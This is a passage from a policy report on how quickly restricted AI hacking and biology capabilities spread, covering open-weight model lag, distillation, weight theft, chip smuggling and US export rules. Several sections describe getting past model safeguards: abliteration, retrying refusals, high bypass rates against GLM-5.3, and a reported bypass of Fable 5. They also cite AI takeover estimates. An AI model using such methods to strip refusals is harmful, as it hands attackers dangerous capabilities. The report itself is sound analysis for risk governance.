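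### Published weights

Researchers have measured open release better than any other route. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked up when the world's best model had last been at that level. The average gap was four months.

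The method favors open-weight models. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as matching a hosted model if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores, which means only that the hosted model's lead is not statistically significant. If the open-weight model's actual score must be higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind on this index.

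The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models on hacking alone. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also covers only hacking, but for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

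| Open-weight model | Released | Skills tested | Months behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI's range for GLM-5.2 comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither model's progress shows that it could break into a well-guarded company. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

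Most of these figures probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests that anyone can download, and *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. Epoch AI adds that companies with hosted models do not always release their best ones, so the frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

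The measured delay also depends on the index used. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, took 93 days to reach the level of one American hosted model. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the leading models.

### The case of Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking, so the spread of that skill directly tests how long a restriction lasts. OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, later the same month. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved about as many hacking puzzles as Mythos Preview but was weaker at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), scoring 41% against 57%. Like Mythos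 Preview, GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI still controlled who could use it.

Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the same exploit test in the summer. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the newest hosted models at hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected this to take another 6 to 12 months.

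Barry's result suggests that GLM-5.3 did not quite match Mythos Preview, since six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, when nobody outside Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 could complete only 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of free models.

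On at least one practical task, the difference between withheld and open-weight models seems to have become small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users and turned them into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's security team had reported that Mythos Preview did similar work for about $2,000 per attack. The tasks were not identical, but a criminal who wanted this ability had to wait roughly half a year for it.

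### How far behind in biology?

There is much less data on biology. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other skills. CAISI recorded how often and how fully GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

General benchmark scores allow a rough guess at the delay. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was one of the hosted models that outscored expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. By January 2026, about nine months later, an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had passed o3's overall score on Epoch AI's index. An overall score is a poor guide to virology knowledge, and a developer may have filtered dangerous biology out of the training text. Still, it would be rash to assume that only hosted models now have the knowledge o3 had in early 2025.

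### What survives a download

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 include systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy of the model.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without tampering with its refusals. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI reworded them with well-known tricks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without any malicious wording. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

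CAISI measured only what users could get by asking. A user who has the weights can also retrain the model or use "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it. Often neither is necessary. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's model safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

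### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distil a hosted model, a developer sends it many questions through the API, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer never sees the original weights, but still saves a great deal of work because it does not have to discover by trial and error how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had published a similar accusation in February, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company that examines each account separately would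 have trouble noticing the distillation.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

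What is known about GLM-5.3 fits the second view better, at least for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. A computer can check whether a practice attack worked, so this kind of training doesn't need answers from a rival's model. Mythos Preview would also have been hard to distil at scale, because only selected organisations could use it. Z.ai may have used American models' answers at other stages, but it did not need mass access to Mythos Preview to nearly match its hacking ability within months.

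Distillation also cannot copy answers that the original model refuses to give. If a hosted model declines to explain how to make a virus more contagious, a rival can still copy its general skill in biology but must get that explanation elsewhere. However, the rival's model need not refuse the same requests, because the rival chooses which answers to train it on.

### Stolen weights

Theft is potentially the fastest route, since a thief gets the complete model at once. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and proposes five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

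| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues meant level 3 to withstand about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Level 5 has to withstand about a thousand people with years and up to $1 billion. Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. The standard Hendrycks and colleagues set for AI companies corresponds roughly to level 3.

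Outsiders can rarely tell which security level a company has reached, because publishing the details would help attackers. Anthropic has described one measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because the files are large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, a thief who could send out only a megabyte per second without setting off an alarm would need 32 days to copy them.

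Two of the best-known leaks of model weights involved no hacking. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A year later an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing. Neither model was especially dangerous, but both leaks show how hard it is to share weights with only a selected group. A spy agency that stole a more capable model would probably keep it to itself, in which case the theft would help another state but not a terrorist.

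### Training the same capability for less

Without a published or stolen model, an attacker would have to wait for the cost of training to fall. If a capability costs C₀ to train today and the attacker can spend C₁, the cost has to halve

n = log₂(C₀ / C₁)

times. For a fall from $100 million to $100,000, the ratio is 1,000 and n is 9.97, or about ten halvings. If each takes eight months, the wait is about 80 months, or 6.6 years. If each takes four months, it is 3.3 years.

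*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the eight-month figure. It estimates how long better methods took to halve the computing needed for a given level of performance between 2012 and 2023. Its range of 5 to 14 months would make the wait anywhere from 4 to nearly 12 years, though cheaper chips would shorten it.

Judging by newer models, the cost now seems to fall faster. According to Epoch AI's data, training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten months later Z.ai published GLM-4.7, which scored slightly higher and took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or 7.5 times fewer. The computing needed therefore halved about 2.9 times in ten months, or roughly once every three and a half months. At that rate, the fall from $100 million to $100,000 would take just under three years.

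This comparison covers only one pair of models, and its computing figures are estimates. GLM-4.7 may owe some of its score to distillation, in which case the score would overstate what someone could achieve without a stronger model to learn from. Developers also pay for staff and failed experiments as well as the training run, so a group with $100,000 and no experience could not simply reproduce what a large company built.

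Even at the fastest of these rates, an attacker would wait years for training to become affordable, whereas open-weight models arrive within months because a company such as Z.ai or Moonshot pays for the training and releases the model for free. The attacker then pays only for the hardware to run it and, if it refuses their requests, for removing its refusals, which cost about $200 for Llama 2. The falling cost of training matters mainly because more companies could publish such a model.

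### The dispute over publishing dangerous weights

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. Wider access addresses a real weakness of Project Glasswing, which helped well-staffed organisations most.

AISI adds that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. These models are also cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such low prices could help a hospital test its own network, but they could also help a criminal attack many hospitals.

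*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his position after a wave of critical flaws came to light in widely used software in October. He thinks AI's hacking risks began to materialise with that wave, but he also takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. A rise in disclosures cannot settle the argument over open weights, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and both attackers and defenders use hosted models as well as open ones.

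For biology, the most explicit attempt to weigh harms against benefits is *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post. It considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if the models were available only in hosted form with good safeguards. This average includes a small chance of a catastrophe, and in most years nobody would die.

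The estimate starts from Covid-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. The author thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so the other 70,000 of the estimated 100,000 must come from a higher probability or from pandemics worse than Covid-19. The author acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to start an epidemic. One widely reported attack could also inspire imitators.

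If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the expected damage is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Publishing the weights, rather than only hosting the model, would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% to offset this. The author doubts that it would.

The author still thinks publication might prevent more deaths than it causes, by reducing the danger that people lose control of much more powerful AI. Researchers outside the leading companies need a model's weights to study its internal workings and retrain it freely, and some use them for safety research. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity through takeover and other causes. With a world population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would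 offset its 100,000 deaths if it reduced those 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000.

Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. The author admitted that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more powerful. If that raised the danger by one part in 16,000, publication would do harm on both counts. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the most capable ones private, and lose little of the benefit. The author agreed that the value of further open models was quite uncertain.

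Because of this uncertainty, the post's author would not campaign for publishing such models, but also advises people worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against publishing them. The author calls the harm from such models a "large tax in blood", and would probably change position once models could speed up AI research by about half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. Meanwhile, the author wants developers to filter virology out of the training text, which might cut the risk by half or more, and to lobby for stricter screening of DNA orders.

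The estimate compares a world with such open-weight models to one without any, so it applies only to the first release. A second model of similar ability would add far fewer deaths.

### Releasing a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers open a model in steps and publish its weights only if credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. A licence is a weak substitute for such evidence. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but the models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

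Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Two weeks may be enough to find obvious faults in a model, but the slow patching under Project Glasswing suggests it is far too short to repair the software the model can attack.

The larger difficulty is that developers do not share a standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. EconoTimes reports on a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that would sort releases into three tiers by comparing each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the best models in the world. The open-weight standard would rise with each stronger open-weight release, as Google's baseline can.

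### How long one developer can hold out

If one developer restricts a hacking capability and the others do not follow, the restriction probably keeps it from people without vetted access for about six months. The period is probably similar for most other skills, judging by the general lag, or up to ten months if private tests are the better guide. For dangerous biology, the evidence is too thin for much more than a guess of under a year. Competing hosted models can match a restricted capability within weeks, as GPT-5.5 partly did, but an attacker would still have to get past their safeguards. An adaptation buffer that depends on one company's restraint is therefore short, and a theft could end it at any time.

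The restriction would last much longer if the companies that publish the most capable open-weight models also withheld the capability. A small group with $100,000 would then have to wait roughly three to seven years for training costs to fall within its budget, unless someone stole and published the weights first. Only a few companies are close enough to the frontier to affect the delay this much, and in 2026 the most important of them, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were Chinese. An American developer acting alone can delay the spread of a capability by a few months, but adding years would require these companies to cooperate.

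## Can AI chips play the part of enriched uranium?

Training a leading AI model requires many advanced chips, which, unlike model weights, have to be manufactured, sold and shipped. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour the nuclear comparison, and Horowitz and Kahn, who reject it in AI Frontiers, both see chips as the closest thing AI has to fissile material. How similar the two are depends on what someone wants the chips for.

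### Making, counting and detecting chips

Production of advanced chips is, if anything, more concentrated than uranium enrichment. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, but only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC of Taiwan relies on those machines to manufacture most advanced chips, and Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, as Pakistan did with centrifuges.

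Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so an inventory should balance exactly, without the measurement error that occurs at a reprocessing plant. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's count for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

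An exact count is useful only if the items are genuine. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* to a congressional committee describes a case that American prosecutors brought in March 2026. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number labels on real servers, then stuck them on fake ones so that inspectors in Southeast Asia would believe the real servers had never left. A nuclear inspector can test a sealed canister by measuring its radiation. The equivalent test for a server would be to switch it on and give it a calculation that only the right chips could finish in time.

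Chips emit no telltale radiation, but large numbers of them use a conspicuous amount of electricity. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. But a cluster of 29,000 chips would need some 37 megawatts before cooling, enough for a small town, and would be hard to hide from satellites or the power company.

### How many chips are enough?

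The number of chips needed for AI varies enormously with the task, whereas a bomb needs roughly the same amount of uranium whoever builds it. The H100 can perform about 988 trillion 16-bit operations a second, judging by a comparison from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption, each chip completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing the total operations used to train a model by this figure gives the number of chips needed to train it in that time.

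| Task | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | About 29,000 |
| Train Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) in 100 days | About 9,700 |
| Train GLM-4.7 (December 2025) in 100 days | About 1,300 |
| Run a published model with a trillion weights | 8 |

The last row follows from the size of the file. Developers can round each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, usually with little loss of quality. A trillion weights then occupy

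10¹² × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 GB

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. A 500 GB model fits, with 140 GB left for the text it is working on. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is about this size. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1,400 GB and need three such servers.

A terrorist group's "significant quantity" of chips may therefore be one machine. That machine would take about a thousand years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but a group that downloads a published model doesn't need to train one. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the defendants in another American case, from March 2026, had ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million. That is roughly $227,000 per server, a price Aum Shinrikyo could easily have paid.

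Renting is far cheaper. If a cloud company charged $3 an hour for each chip, an eight-chip server would cost $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. A group could also use the open-weight model without renting a server, by paying a company that already runs it and charges by the request.

Having only one server limits how much a group can do at once. That hardly matters to someone who wants advice on a pathogen, since a few long conversations may be enough. It matters more to criminals who want hacking agents to attack thousands of companies at the same time, so a shortage of chips could reduce the number of such attacks without preventing any particular one.

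Chips also age differently from uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so if someone steals enough for a bomb today, it will still be enough in a century. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022, so a country competing to train the best models has to keep replacing its chips. But an old chip runs an old model as well as before. If that model can help someone make a weapon, a second-hand server will be enough to run it, and the supply of second-hand servers grows whenever a data centre upgrades.

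### Smuggling by the hundred thousand

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, those chips would have supplied 6% of the computing power China acquired that year for running models and 10% of what it acquired for training them.

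Epoch AI's newer study, which covers 2024 and 2025, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the likely sales of each. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converted them all into H100-equivalents.

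| Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From missing chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From black-market sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess was a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. Two cases, Megaspeed and the one with the fake servers, also make up nearly nine-tenths of the missing chips on its list, and most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

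Other estimates are similar, but the agreement is weaker evidence because Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about sellers from the CNAS study. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis's own data, which put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip accounts for 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. Epoch AI's median is lower, at 466,000 actual chips, but the SemiAnalysis figure may include some chips from 2026.

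Nothing like this has happened with fissile material. The last known kilogram-scale seizure was in 1994. If eight chips count as a significant quantity, Epoch AI's median estimate amounts to about 58,000 significant quantities in two years.

Prosecutors have begun to respond. On 19 March 2026, authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in the fake-server case, which involves $2.5 billion of equipment. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling chip technology to China. More than half of that was a single penalty against Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment, so the fines for smuggling the chips themselves look small compared with the value of the trade.

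The smuggling is also evidence that the controls hurt China. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, which buyers would not pay if equally good chips were available legally. Some China specialists quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) argue that China would not need to smuggle on this scale if it had comparable technology. Epoch AI's figures imply that even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Large numbers of chips have got past the controls, but the controls have probably still made training large models slower and more expensive for Chinese companies.

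### Export rules that keep moving

American chip rules have changed almost every year, and not always in the same direction, while the limits on fissile material change little from decade to decade. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have sorted countries into tiers, set computing power quotas for many of them, and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, which had never been enforced.

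In January 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, its Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that loosening of this kind could shrink the performance gap created by the export rules from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. It is hard to imagine nuclear suppliers raising the enrichment level they are willing to export in a similar way.

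Until the rules tightened again in November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them legally in another country. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials began to map this practice after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Uranium controls do not have this problem with remote use, because nobody can make a bomb with uranium that stays in storage in another country.

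A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already had them has 90 days to get it. Much ordinary business runs on the same chips, and the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

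Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the commerce secretary judged that these countries pose an unusually high risk of passing chips on. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights.

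Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) gives the example of 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which scores 4,800. An H100 scores 988 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

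This threshold comes closer to a significant quantity than anything else in AI policy, and it suits a policy aimed at large developers. On the assumptions used above, 760 H100s would take three and a half years to match the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they could match GLM-4.7's in under six months. The threshold may therefore already be too high to stop a company from training a fairly capable model. One eight-chip server is about 1% of the threshold.

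### Checking where a chip is

Congress may soon require something closer to the cameras and seals used in nuclear safeguards. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November legislators were negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

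The draft would let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as inspecting data centres, accepting the owner's word, or making chips respond to signals that reveal their approximate location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

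The methods differ greatly in strength. An owner who has smuggled a chip can also lie about it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the fake servers show why surprise matters. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose its first requirements, while open-weight models can match a restricted ability in six months.

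Location checks could help considerably against smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes them as a way to help officials detect possible diversion, which they now often discover only after the chips are gone. A chip that stopped responding would be a reason to investigate.

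But a location check cannot identify the user. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia passes the check whether the customer is a local bank, a Chinese AI developer or a terrorist with a stolen credit card. Someone also has to check the customers. The November rule requires data centres to do this, but only for large amounts of computing power and only to find out whether a customer is tied to an embargoed country.

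### Counting chips because they can be counted

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that policy has come to focus on chips for the wrong reason. They trace this to researchers' finding that language models improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them. The finding gave officials, who were used to licensing shipments of physical goods, a single measurable quantity that seemed to indicate danger. President Biden justified his 2023 order on AI by the risk of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but set its trigger at 10²⁶ training operations. In their view, computing power was at first only a proxy for the danger but gradually became the objective.

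Gupta and Reddie see two problems, one of them political. No administration defined which harms the controls were meant to prevent, so opponents could attack the rules as a burden on industry without having to show that people would remain safe if the rules were dropped. They note that when the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited business and diplomacy and did not discuss weapons.

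The other drawback is that limits on computing power miss dangerous systems that need little of it. Ukraine's army uses AI models with only millions of weights, on small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training models to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Chinese companies also trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules of the time.

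These examples support different conclusions. The Ukrainian models show convincingly that a limit on large clusters cannot keep AI out of weapons. They are little help in judging the danger that a general-purpose model will guide a novice through making a pathogen, since a model that only recognises tanks cannot do that. DeepSeek-R1 is partly evidence of a badly written rule. Chipmakers could meet the 2022 limits by slowing the connections between chips, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply. Chinese companies could therefore buy chips almost as useful for training as the banned ones.

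Supporters of chip controls can also reply that the capability of the best models still tracks computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a close correlation between computing power and benchmark scores, and Gupta and Reddie themselves describe the research behind it. AI companies still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Limiting chips is thus a reasonable way to hold back anyone trying to train the world's most capable general-purpose model.

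That reply supports using computing power to measure who can reach the frontier first, but not who can do harm with a capability that someone else has already published. The cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability keeps falling, and a single server is enough to run one. Gupta and Reddie would keep chip thresholds but base them on tests of what models can do. If testers found that an optimised model could discover software flaws on a few mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its limits. For some tasks, such a test might show that no practical limit on chips was low enough.

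### Slowing a state, missing a cell

Chip controls against a rival state work somewhat like export controls on enrichment equipment. The target state needs a large quantity, has to keep buying, and builds installations that satellites can see. The controls can still be useful if smugglers supply part of what it needs, because getting the rest takes extra time and money. The United States used the same kind of pressure on Pakistan and Iran. As with chips, that pressure was limited because a determined government could eventually build its own industry.

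Small groups escape these controls almost entirely. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a college student with six chips, nearly a server's worth, but most groups would not need to smuggle anything because they could buy second-hand equipment or rent it. To stop them by controlling chips, a government would have to watch millions of machines, much as the inspectors in Toner's uranium story would have to watch everyone's gardens.

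Chip controls can still affect small groups indirectly. The open-weight models a terrorist might download come from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which need thousands of chips to train them. If the November rule delays their next models by six months, defenders gain six months before anyone can download the new abilities.

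## Can a government decide who uses a model?

Controls on chips affect who can train a model or run a downloaded one. A government can also tell the company that hosts a finished model which customers it may serve. The United States tried this in June 2026, with restrictions that lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

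### An order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency had until 1 August to design it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Some of the people involved wanted to make the review compulsory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary version and a 30-day limit. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for a sentence saying that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

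The sentence limited only what officials could do under that part of the executive order. The Commerce Department had separate powers over exports under a 2018 law, and it used them ten days later.

### Released on Tuesday, withdrawn on Friday

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that blocked many hacking-related requests, including a lot of harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

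At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

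The letter had been prompted by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's model safeguards. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) writes that this made the White House worry about Chinese access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a core, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5. This helps explain why a fault in a public product alarmed officials.

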